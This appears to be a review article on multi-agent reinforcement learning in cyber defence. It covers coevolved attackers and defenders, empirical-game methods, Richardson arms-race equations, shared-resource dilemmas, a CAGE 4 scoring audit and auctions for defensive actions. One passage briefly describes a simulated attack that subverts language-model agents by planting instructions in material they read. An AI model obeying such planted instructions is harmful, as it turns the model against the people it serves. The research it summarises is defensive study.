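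A neural network that trains on new attacks can get worse at recognising old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. An attacker could go back to a method the defender had learned to stop. Keeping every old example and retraining on all of them would help, but a busy computer network may produce too much traffic to make this practical. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend *continual learning*, a family of methods for learning new tasks without losing old ones.

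They also object to treating the contest as zero-sum, because both sides have some interest in keeping services available. A botnet's operator needs the network to keep running, and noticeable damage may provoke the defender into shutting it down.

### Coevolved teams in CAGE Challenge 4

Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, compared training one side with training both. They extended CAGE Challenge 4 so that both attacking and defending teams could learn. They used evolutionary algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. These algorithms score a population of policies, favour the better ones and make random changes to produce the next generation. In coevolution, each policy's score comes from games against the other side's population, which is also evolving.

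Each population had ten members and evolved for at least 20 generations. Games lasted 75 steps, and there were six trials. Both attackers and defenders scored lower under coevolution than when they evolved alone against a fixed opponent, and their scores fluctuated more. One of the methods showed signs of oscillation.

Coevolution did not necessarily produce worse teams, even though their scores were lower. In the earlier server and laptop game, an attacker can do 3 damage to a defender whose choice is fixed, and a defender can avoid all damage from an attacker whose choice is fixed. The equilibrium damage of 3/4 is worse for each side than facing a fixed opponent, but both policies are much harder to exploit.

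The fixed attacker was also very easy to beat. At least one defending team in the first, random generation already had a perfect score, so the high scores of defenders that evolved alone are weak evidence of their quality. It would be fairer to test both kinds of team against opponents that neither had met in training, which Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do.

### When the attacker stops winning

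If one side wins almost every game, the other has few successes to learn from. Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) report such a contest in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, where the attacker's win rate stayed close to zero with the standard settings. The attacker tried to break into a machine with 10 to 15 ports, three to seven of them vulnerable, and had to send at least 300 requests to a vulnerable port to succeed. The defender could limit traffic, close ports or set traps.

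The rules probably explain much of this. The attacker won more often when scans never revealed traps, and less often when a break-in needed 400 requests instead of 300. It also learned more slowly with the higher requirement, because it succeeded less often. The training schedule may have added to the attacker's difficulty. Its share of random actions fell from 100% to the minimum of 5% within about 600 episodes, so an attacker that had rarely won by then had little chance of finding a better approach.

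The study is weak evidence. Shahid and colleagues describe the agents as deep Q-networks in some places and as tables of values in others, and they give the length of training as both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. They call the game zero-sum, but under the published rewards an attacker loses 80 points for hitting a trap, while the defender gains 100 for a successful defence. The result illustrates how one side can collapse, but it doesn't show that defenders generally win arms races.

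### Building a game from trained policies

To avoid chasing only the latest opponent, researchers can keep every trained policy and work out how often each side should use each one. They run the simulator for every pair of saved attackers and defenders and put each pair's average result in a table like the small ones above. This table describes an *empirical game*, so called because its payoffs come from simulation rather than a formula. Researchers can then use the double oracle method to solve the game and add newly trained policies to it, a combination known as *policy-space response oracles*.

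In the two-attack example, the table would soon contain both attacks and both defences, and the solution would be for each side to use each of its two options half the time. The cycle would end because neither side could gain by returning to an old policy.

The table grows quickly, however, from nine pairs with three policies per side to 196 with 14. Each pair needs several simulator runs because the outcomes are partly random. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) reduce the number of runs by simulating only some of the pairs and predicting the other payoffs with a model trained on all those measured so far. They mostly simulate pairs that are likely to affect the equilibrium and whose predicted payoffs are uncertain. They also simulate a few random pairs, in case the model's uncertainty estimates miss some errors.

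The method works because some errors in the table are harmless. Let $D_{ij}$ be the true payoff of defender policy $i$ against attacker policy $j$, $\hat D_{ij}$ the estimate, and $q_j$ the probability of attacker policy $j$ at the equilibrium of the estimated game. The most the defender could gain by switching to another policy in the table is then no more than

$$2\max_i \sum_j q_j\,\bigl|\hat D_{ij} - D_{ij}\bigr|.$$

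An older bound is twice the largest error anywhere in the table. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the estimates are wrong by 0.3 for an attacker policy that the equilibrium never uses and by 0.02 for all the others. The older bound is then 0.6, and the new one is 0.04. A matching formula applies to the attacker. Calculating either requires the true payoffs, so Lanier and colleagues also derive a guarantee that needs only simulated payoffs.

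They tested the method on synthetic games with 21 policies per side, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The table shows exploitability after twelve rounds, averaged over 16 repetitions and expressed as a fraction of the payoff range. In the first game, each policy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs.

| Choice of pairs to simulate | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto | Simulator runs |
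| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lanier and colleagues' method | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search, an older method | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Random pairs | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Every pair | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

In the hidden-quality game, the new method did about as well as simulating every pair of policies and needed only a third of the runs. In Blotto, simulating every pair was clearly better. The hidden-quality equilibrium uses only two policies per side, so it depends on 80 of the 441 pairs, while the Blotto equilibrium uses twelve per side and depends on 360. The method therefore saves the fewest runs when good play requires mixing many policies.

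Lanier and colleagues also tested their method on two security simulators, CyGym and an extension of it, where it had the lowest exploitability when only a few pairs could be simulated. The other methods mostly caught up as the number increased. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, all the methods that simulated any new pairs did equally well. In CyGym and its extension, exploitability counts only gains from switching to policies already in a small table, with six or seven per side, so a newly trained attacker might still find a weakness. Tables that need less simulation make it possible to run more rounds of training, but they don't make any single round better at finding the best attack.

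### Training attackers against frozen defenders

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, looked for such weaknesses in existing defenders. They froze four defenders built for CAGE Challenge 4 and one built for CyberWheel, then trained two attackers against each. One attacker used language models to plan and write complete attack programs, and reinforcement learning improved its planner. The other was an ordinary reinforcement learning attacker, included for comparison. The table gives the defenders' average scores.

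| Defender | Against the standard script | Against the ordinary learned attacker | Against the Trident attacker | Loss relative to the script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNN (CAGE 4) | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| HMARL3 (CAGE 4) | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| HMARL4 (CAGE 4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL (CAGE 4) | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| PPO (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

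The average loss in CAGE 4 was 628%, but the percentages depend heavily on how well each defender did against the scripted attacker. HMARL4 lost more points than HMARL3 (about 1,300 versus about 720), but its percentage loss was much smaller.

All five defenders did far worse against a trained attacker than in their usual tests. In CAGE 4, the ordinary attacker did not expose most of this weakness. It lowered scores by only 36% on average, and did less damage to HMARL4 than the script did. A researcher who used only this attacker could have concluded that the CAGE 4 defenders were fairly robust. In CyberWheel, however, the ordinary attacker did slightly more damage than Trident, so finding the CyberWheel defender's weakness didn't require a language model.

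These losses aren't exactly the same as exploitability, because some of the damage might be unavoidable for any defender facing a capable attacker. Retraining the defenders against the new attackers would help show how much of it is unavoidable, but Masukawa and colleagues left that for future work. Their attackers could also practise repeatedly against the exact defender they would face, which a real intruder may be unable to do.

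### Language models as attackers and as targets

Training made a large difference to the Trident attackers. The same planner without training lowered the CAGE 4 scores by 183% on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, also not trained for the task, lowered them by 49%. These figures don't rank the two models fairly, because Masukawa and colleagues developed their prompts around the smaller one. The figures for untrained models also leave out programs that failed to run, while the trained attacker's average includes its failures.

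Hemberg and colleagues used language models to rewrite the code of attacking and defending policies between generations. About 92% of GPT-3.5's rewrites were valid programs, as were 99% of those by Phi-4, which they ran locally. But when both sides evolved, attackers and defenders scored lower with GPT-3.5's rewrites than with ordinary random changes.

In the extension of CyGym by Lanier and colleagues, the network under attack consists of language-model agents. The attacker tries to turn them to its own goals by planting instructions in material they read. The defender can inspect, reset or isolate agents, but gets only noisy signals about which ones the attacker has subverted. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe the agents to find out which it still controls.

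None of these experiments pits a language-model attacker that learns against a language-model defender that also learns. Masukawa and colleagues expect stronger attackers, citing Anthropic's report that its Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and finding flaws is a different task from beating a defender who responds.

### When attackers gain new actions

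The attackers in Trident found better ways to use actions they already had. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) gave attackers two new actions in CAGE Challenge 2, then retrained a defender to cope with them. One was denial of service, which floods a machine with traffic. The other was a stealthier exploit, which the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

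The first trained attackers had no new actions. The best of them disrupted the operational server in 66% of steps against Cardiff's competition-winning agent, while the two standard scripts never disrupted it. An attacker trained on the competition's reward disrupted it in only 3% of steps. The more successful attackers received rewards for each stage of progress towards the server, which gave them more to learn from. The winning agent therefore had a serious weakness even without new attack actions, but a learning attacker could miss it if its reward was a poor guide.

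KEEP, a graph-based defender by King and colleagues, allowed no disruption by any of the attackers in the original game, but it allowed some once the new actions were added.

| New actions | Steps with disruption before retraining | Steps with disruption after retraining | Score against B-line after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | −17.8 |
| Denial of service | 43% | 0% | −19.1 |
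| Stealthier exploit | 71% | 8% | −24.9 |
| Both | 63% | 0% | −21.2 |

KEEP scored −14.9 against B-line, a familiar opponent, before retraining and slightly worse afterwards. Its score against Meander fell from −16.8 to between −18.8 and −21.7. Potteiger and colleagues had kept both scripts in the training mixture alongside the new attacker, which probably limited the losses.

The attacker with both new actions caused disruption less often than the one with only the stealthier exploit. Adding denial of service couldn't make an optimal attacker do worse on this measure, because the attacker could choose not to use it. But the training reward encouraged this attacker to use denial of service on at least three machines before moving on, so it may have missed a better plan.

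The experiment covers only one round of an arms race. Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender against the same learned attacker it had trained with, and don't report training a new attacker against it. KEEP's results after retraining were near-perfect, but it could still have a weakness that only a new attacker would find, as Shah and colleagues' alert agent did.

### Arms races as growing stocks

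The experiments above mostly concern what each side does with its capabilities. Older theory is about how much capability each side builds. In the first half of the twentieth century, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races between states with two equations. If $x$ and $y$ are the two sides' levels of arms, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

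Here $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much the burden of its own arms holds each side back. The constants $g$ and $h$ stand for reasons to arm that don't depend on the other side's current level of arms, such as an old grievance.

If $ab$ is greater than $kl$, the burden outweighs the reaction and both levels settle. For example, two identical sides with $a = b = 0.5$ and $g = h = 1$ both settle at a level of 10 if each reacts with strength 0.4. If the strength is 0.6, both levels grow without limit.

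Richardson's equations can't produce the cycles of the two-attack example when both sides react positively. Each of his states responds to more arms with more arms, whereas in the two-attack example the defender tries to match the attacker's choice and the attacker tries to avoid the defender's. His variables also measure only the amount of arms, so the equations might describe two sides that buy ever more computing power, but not an attacker that switches from passwords to software flaws. The equations also keep each side's reactions fixed, but an attacker that maximises its profit may give up against a strong enough defence, as in the contest models of escalation.

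In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve System develop a newer model in which the attacker's and defender's capabilities accumulate over time. Their main concern is financial institutions that all depend on the same AI model. They distinguish defences that last from defences that have to be renewed. Removing a dangerous function from a system permanently protects it against attacks on that function, however capable attackers become. Measures that only weaken an attack have to grow as fast as the attacker's capability. Detection becomes less effective over time, and the defender has to re-establish it against the attacker's full capability.

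Suppose the attacker's capability rises from 100 to 110. In this model, the defender has to add about 10% to its weakening measures, but it needs a new detection effort scaled to the full 110. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that faster AI progress makes structural prevention more important relative to detection, but this depends on the assumption that detection wears out while prevention lasts. The work is preliminary, its numbers are illustrative, and no agents learned to play the game.

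Among the experiments with learned agents, Hammar and Stadler's game comes closest to letting them invest in capability. A defender that uses a round to improve detection on a machine is more likely to notice each later failed attack there. But the levels reset after each game, and the attacker's points count against only one machine, so they are more like progress on a particular attack than a skill it can reuse. In the study by Potteiger and colleagues, the attacker gains lasting capabilities in the form of new actions, but it receives them without having to give anything up. To study investment directly, researchers would need a simulator that lets each side give up some of its current effort in return for actions it can use in later games. They could then see whether an agent invests more when its rival does, as Richardson's equations assume.

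## Several defenders drawing on the same resource

Defenders that face the same attacker can still compete with each other for shared capacity, because whatever one defender uses in a given hour is unavailable to the others. Two hospitals might share an incident response team that can't rebuild servers at both sites at once. Two departments might send their alerts to the same analysts, or restore backups over the same network link and slow each other down.

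How much the defenders compete depends on their rewards. Defenders that share one reward gain as much from a repair in another department as from one in their own. If they have separate rewards but draw on a common pool, each gets the whole benefit of what it takes, while the others bear much of the loss. One defender's work can also protect the others. For example, cleaning one department's machines leaves the attacker with fewer places from which to attack the next.

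### Over-claiming a repair team

Suppose departments A and B share a repair team, and each decides every day how many machines to send. A repair prevents 12 units of damage, less 1 for every request in that day's queue, because intruders stay longer when the queue is longer. If A sends $x_A$ machines and B sends $x_B$, the repairs save A

$$x_A\,(12 - x_A - x_B).$$

| | B sends 3 | B sends 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
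| A sends 3 | A saves 18, B saves 18 | A saves 15, B saves 20 |
| A sends 4 | A saves 20, B saves 15 | A saves 16, B saves 16 |

Sending a fourth machine is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each therefore sends four and prevents 16 units of damage, although each would prevent 18 if both sent three. With five departments, each sends two machines in equilibrium, and together they prevent 20 units of damage out of a possible 36.

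A shared reward would remove this problem. When B sends three machines, A gains 2 units by sending its fourth machine, but B loses 3, so a defender rewarded for their combined total would not send it.

If the departments instead share a budget that carries over, one defender may use what another has saved. Saving is then worth less than it would be with a private budget, and spending early may be a best response. A test for hoarding would have to hold the other defenders' policies fixed as well as the attacker's.

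### When one defender's security protects another

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied spillovers under the name *interdependent security*. One of their examples was an airline that screens its own bags carefully but accepts transferred bags from an airline that does not.

Suppose two offices have connected networks, and a breach would cost either one 100. An unsecured office has a 40% chance of a direct breach and a 20% chance of passing an intrusion to its neighbour. Securing an office costs 35 and stops direct attacks on it, but not intrusions from its neighbour. The table gives one office's average loss, including what it spends on security.

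| | Neighbour is secure | Neighbour is not secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure the office | 35 | 55 |
| Leave it unsecured | 40 | 52 |

Each office should do whatever its neighbour does, so there are two equilibria, and both offices are worse off in the one where neither is secure. In general, if $p$ is the chance of a direct breach, $q$ the chance of an intrusion from an unsecured neighbour and $L$ the loss, security is worth up to $pL$ next to a secure neighbour but only $p(1-q)L$ next to an unsecured one. It is worth less next to an unsecured neighbour because the office may suffer the same loss anyway. If security cost 45 in this example, neither office would buy it and each would lose 52 on average, even though both would be better off if both bought it.

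Defenders therefore tend to use too much of a common pool and to invest too little in protection that also benefits others. On a real network, these two effects can partly offset each other. If each of A's repairs also spared B 1 unit of damage, A's fourth request would leave the two departments' combined savings unchanged.

### What learning agents did in general resource games

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied competition for common resources in simple video games. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), they trained two agents to play Gathering, in which each agent receives 1 point for every apple it collects. A collected apple returns after a fixed time. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent receives any reward for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to get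 more apples.

Each agent had its own deep Q-network and learned independently. After 40 million steps, the agents fired more often in versions of the game where apples returned slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. The differences appeared early in training, and when further learning changed how often the agents fired, they almost always fired more. When Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive policies with peaceful ones, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the repair example.

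The second game, Wolfpack, resembles the case where one defender's protection spills over to others. When one wolf catches the prey, any partner close enough also receives a reward. The wolves hunted together more often when the group reward was larger or when it reached partners further away.

The apples in Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. If the agents pick every apple in an area, none return until the next episode. A single agent learned to harvest at a sustainable rate, but a group went through three phases:

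- For about 900 episodes, the agents moved almost at random at first, and apples stayed plentiful.
- The agents then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted randomly.
- From about episode 1,500, they learned to fire a beam that removed a rival for 25 steps. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

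The recovery came from fighting rather than restraint. The agents fired at each other more and more, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents depleted the apples much more. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it harvested sustainably and collected more than they did.

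The repair example shows why excluding a rival can increase both the excluder's saving and the combined saving. If A could lock B out, A would send six machines a day and save 36 instead of 16. The combined saving would rise from 32 to 36, but B would save nothing.

### Would cyber defenders do the same?

Neither game has an attacker or a network, so the results would apply to cyber defence only if the defenders had separate rewards and the resource were scarce enough for one defender's use to harm another. A defender would also need some way to exclude its rivals, such as marking all its requests as urgent or keeping the response team on standby.

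Spillovers would also have to be weak. An agent that removes a rival in Gathering is not harmed by the rival's absence, but a defender that locks out its neighbour may create a route for the attacker. In the repair example, excluding B stops being worthwhile once intrusions spreading from B do more than 20 units of damage to A per day.

The depletion result also requires a resource that recovers more slowly when little of it is left. A repair team has the same hours available the next day however busy it was, so its hours are more like the apples in Gathering. A team whose analysts resign when the workload gets too heavy would be closer to the common-pool game.

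### Five defenders with one reward

The defenders in CAGE Challenge 4 share a reward, which removes the first of these conditions. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents the challenge as a way to test whether teams of learning agents can protect networks that are too large for one agent.

The network supports military missions. It includes two deployed networks, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone, and each of these four zones has its own defender. A fifth defender protects the whole headquarters network. Nobody defends the contractor network, where the attacker starts and always keeps a foothold. Each zone has up to 16 machines, and the number changes between episodes. Under the rules in *cage challenge 4*, some defenders can exchange messages, but each message has only 8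 bits.

Simulated users work on every machine. The team loses points when a user can't work, can't reach a service, or reaches a compromised one, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The penalties change as missions begin and end. In the first phase, the team loses 1 point each time a user in Operational Zone A can't work. While that zone's mission is active, the team loses 10 points for the same failure there, but still loses 1 when it happens at headquarters.

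A defender can also block traffic between its zone and another. This may keep an intruder out, but it can also stop users from reaching services they need. A defender rewarded only for keeping its own zone free of intruders would have an incentive to leave the block in place. The shared reward also falls when users can't reach those services.

The standard rules also give the defenders little to compete for. Each defender has its own actions, and they don't share a repair team. The defenders in Silva's experiments did share a budget of 50 Restores, but they too were working towards a common goal. The coevolved teams of Hemberg and colleagues and the Trident attacks involve contests between teams, so they provide little evidence about rivalry within a team.

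Sharing a reward doesn't guarantee good teamwork. Each defender sees only part of the network, and when the score falls, it may not be able to tell whether its own action caused the drop. It may therefore learn to overuse Restore, even though it gains nothing at its teammates' expense. A shared reward also requires an owner who cares about the whole network, which two separate companies don't have.

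### What a CAGE 4 score measures

A team's score doesn't show how well its members used their resources. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the simulator and two defenders that other researchers often use for comparison: King and colleagues' KEEP, and H-MARL Expert, which has a hierarchy of policies. The researchers reproduced both published scores to within about 2.5 points, so their doubts are mainly about what the scores mean.

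In CAGE 4, a Restore occupies a defender for five steps and a Remove for three. If a defender sends another action before the current one has finished, the simulator discards it without an error message. Every Restore a defender sends deducts 1 point from the team's score, even if the simulator discards it. The challenge's reward tables don't list this deduction, and the standard observations don't show whether an agent is busy.

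KEEP and H-MARL both check whether they are busy before they act. Rice and colleagues switched these checks off to see how much they helped.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score with the check | −187 | −136 |
| Score without the check | −287 | −282 |
| Restores sent per episode, with the check | 77 | 37 |
| Share of lost points due to Restores, with the check | 41% | 27% |

Without its check, H-MARL carried out exactly the same actions but lost 146 more points per episode, all from Restores that never ran. Even with the checks on, Restore deductions account for 40 points of the 51-point gap between the two defenders. H-MARL therefore scores better mostly because it sends fewer Restores, with reduced disruption contributing much less.

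Chance also has a large effect on scores. KEEP draws each action from learned probabilities, but the official evaluation fixes only the random numbers that generate the network. About 89% of the variation between KEEP's episodes came from its own random choices. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65-point gap between the top two entries on the leaderboard. Retraining adds more variation. When the researchers trained KEEP from scratch three times, after repairing some faults in its training program, the final scores ranged from −317 to −190.

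Rice and colleagues also examined *recovery precision*, the share of recovery actions that target a machine the attacker holds. Of KEEP's Restores, 46% were correct judged by the true state of the network, and 72% judged by whether an alert had named the machine since its last recovery. A simple rule given every intrusion as input had 65% precision by the first measure but scored 333 points lower than KEEP, because it sent hundreds of Restores to busy defenders. When the rule waited until a defender was free, the difference in score shrank to about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

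The audit also covered the leaderboard and four 2026 papers that report CAGE 4 results, including Trident. None of the five gave all the details needed to compare its results with others: the exact version of the defender, how the researchers sampled its actions and measured the spread, how they scored it, and which attacker it faced.

These findings raise the question of whether the Restore counts in Silva's experiments, which the audit didn't examine, include discarded requests. Five defenders without a budget would have to spend 62% to 86% of their time restoring machines to complete the reported 311 to 430 Restores per episode. If the counts include discarded requests, the defenders did much less restoring than the figures suggest, and the drop to 15.5 under a budget may partly reflect fewer wasted requests.

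The audit covers one simulator and two defenders. Both defenders check whether they are busy, so discarded actions don't explain their published scores. Rice and colleagues did not run a defender built only on the standard observations, which would probably be the most affected by discarded actions.

### Auctioning defensive actions

When defenders have separate rewards, designers can limit over-claiming by subtracting from each defender's reward the harm its requests do to others. In the repair example, A gains 2 units from its fourth request and B loses 3. If B's loss were subtracted from A's reward, A would stop at three requests. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction uses the same idea. Each bidder pays the amount the other bidders lose because it takes part, so no bidder can gain by exaggerating what a resource is worth to it.

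Pham, Vaze and Chin (2025), in *Strategic Cyber Defense via Reinforcement Learning-Guided Combinatorial Auctions*, designed a learned auction for CAGE Challenge 2. Before an episode starts, the machines on the network bid for combinations of Analyse, Remove and Restore. Each action can go to only one machine. The bids come from the competition-winning Cardiff agent, whose neural network estimates the long-term value of each action on each machine.

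A second neural network sets which actions each bidder gets and how much it pays. Its training rewards high total payments and penalises *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting its values. Regret fell close to zero within 10,000 training iterations. The auction mostly assigned Remove, alone or with Analyse, and often favoured user machines, the attacker's usual route to the servers. When bidders misreported their values, the auction spread its actions more widely but mostly kept the same order of priority among the machines.

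Pham and colleagues did not compare the auction with other defenders, so it is unclear whether it would improve security. High payments don't mean the network is safe. They found a correlation of 0.96 between what the auction assigned and how often the defender acted on each kind of machine, but the reported significance level corresponds to only four data points. The bids also came from the defender's own value estimates, so some agreement is unsurprising. The correlation between what the auction assigned and the attacker's activity was 0.53 and not statistically significant.

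The bidders don't have separate interests either, since a single agent trained on one reward supplied all their values. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that these values reflect the return to the whole network, not the benefit to each machine. Training the bidders separately would be a harder test of whether the payments discourage exaggeration, because each bidder could then learn to overstate its values.

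### Training defenders to contest a free-rider

Defenders could also discourage over-claiming without a central auction, by competing for the resource whenever one of them takes too much. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) tested this in an abstract game with six agents. One unit of a resource is available at each of 100 steps, and each agent either claims it or yields. A sole claimer gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is wasted and they share the rest equally. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received least.

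Suppose a free-rider claims the resource at every step. If the others yield, it gets everything. If one of them contests the claim, both receive $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the fraction of the resource wasted. When $c = 0.5$, the contester gets 0.25 instead of nothing, and the free-rider gets 0.25 instead of 1. But agents that always contested would waste half the resource even when nobody was free-riding, so they have to work out from past claims whether anyone is.

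Savcı trained cooperative agents against a growing pool of learned free-riders, a method similar to the double oracle. Without a free-rider, the cooperative agents took turns and wasted almost nothing. The table shows how much a free-rider took as a multiple of its fair share, where 1 is fair and 6 is everything. The last column uses whichever free-rider did better, a newly trained one or one that always claimed. The two columns of results come from different sets of training runs.

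| Share wasted when agents compete | Contester's gain per step | Newly trained free-rider | Worse of the two free-riders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.35 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

The trained free-riders learned to avoid provoking the others. In the tests at 50% and 90% waste, they claimed almost nothing for the first three-quarters of the game, then claimed about 65% of the time in the last quarter, when the others had little time left to respond. A free-rider that always claims, regardless of how the others might respond, does best when competition wastes most of the resource, because the others then gain little by contesting.

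A lone free-rider is also harder to notice in a larger group. When Savcı put the six-agent policy into teams of 24, with 90% waste, one free-rider got 8.8 times its fair share, or about 37% of the resource delivered. The method failed almost completely when contested units went to the richest claimer, because poorer agents then gained nothing by contesting.

The game also gives every agent the same need, but on a network the defender that requests the most repairs may be the one under attack. Agents trained to equalise shares would contest its requests, wasting repair capacity when the team needed it most. An attacker could exploit this by concentrating on one zone until the other defenders treated that zone's defender as a free-rider. An auction could allow for unequal needs if the defender under attack bid more, which would require its learned values to rise with the threat and its budget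 to cover the higher bids.
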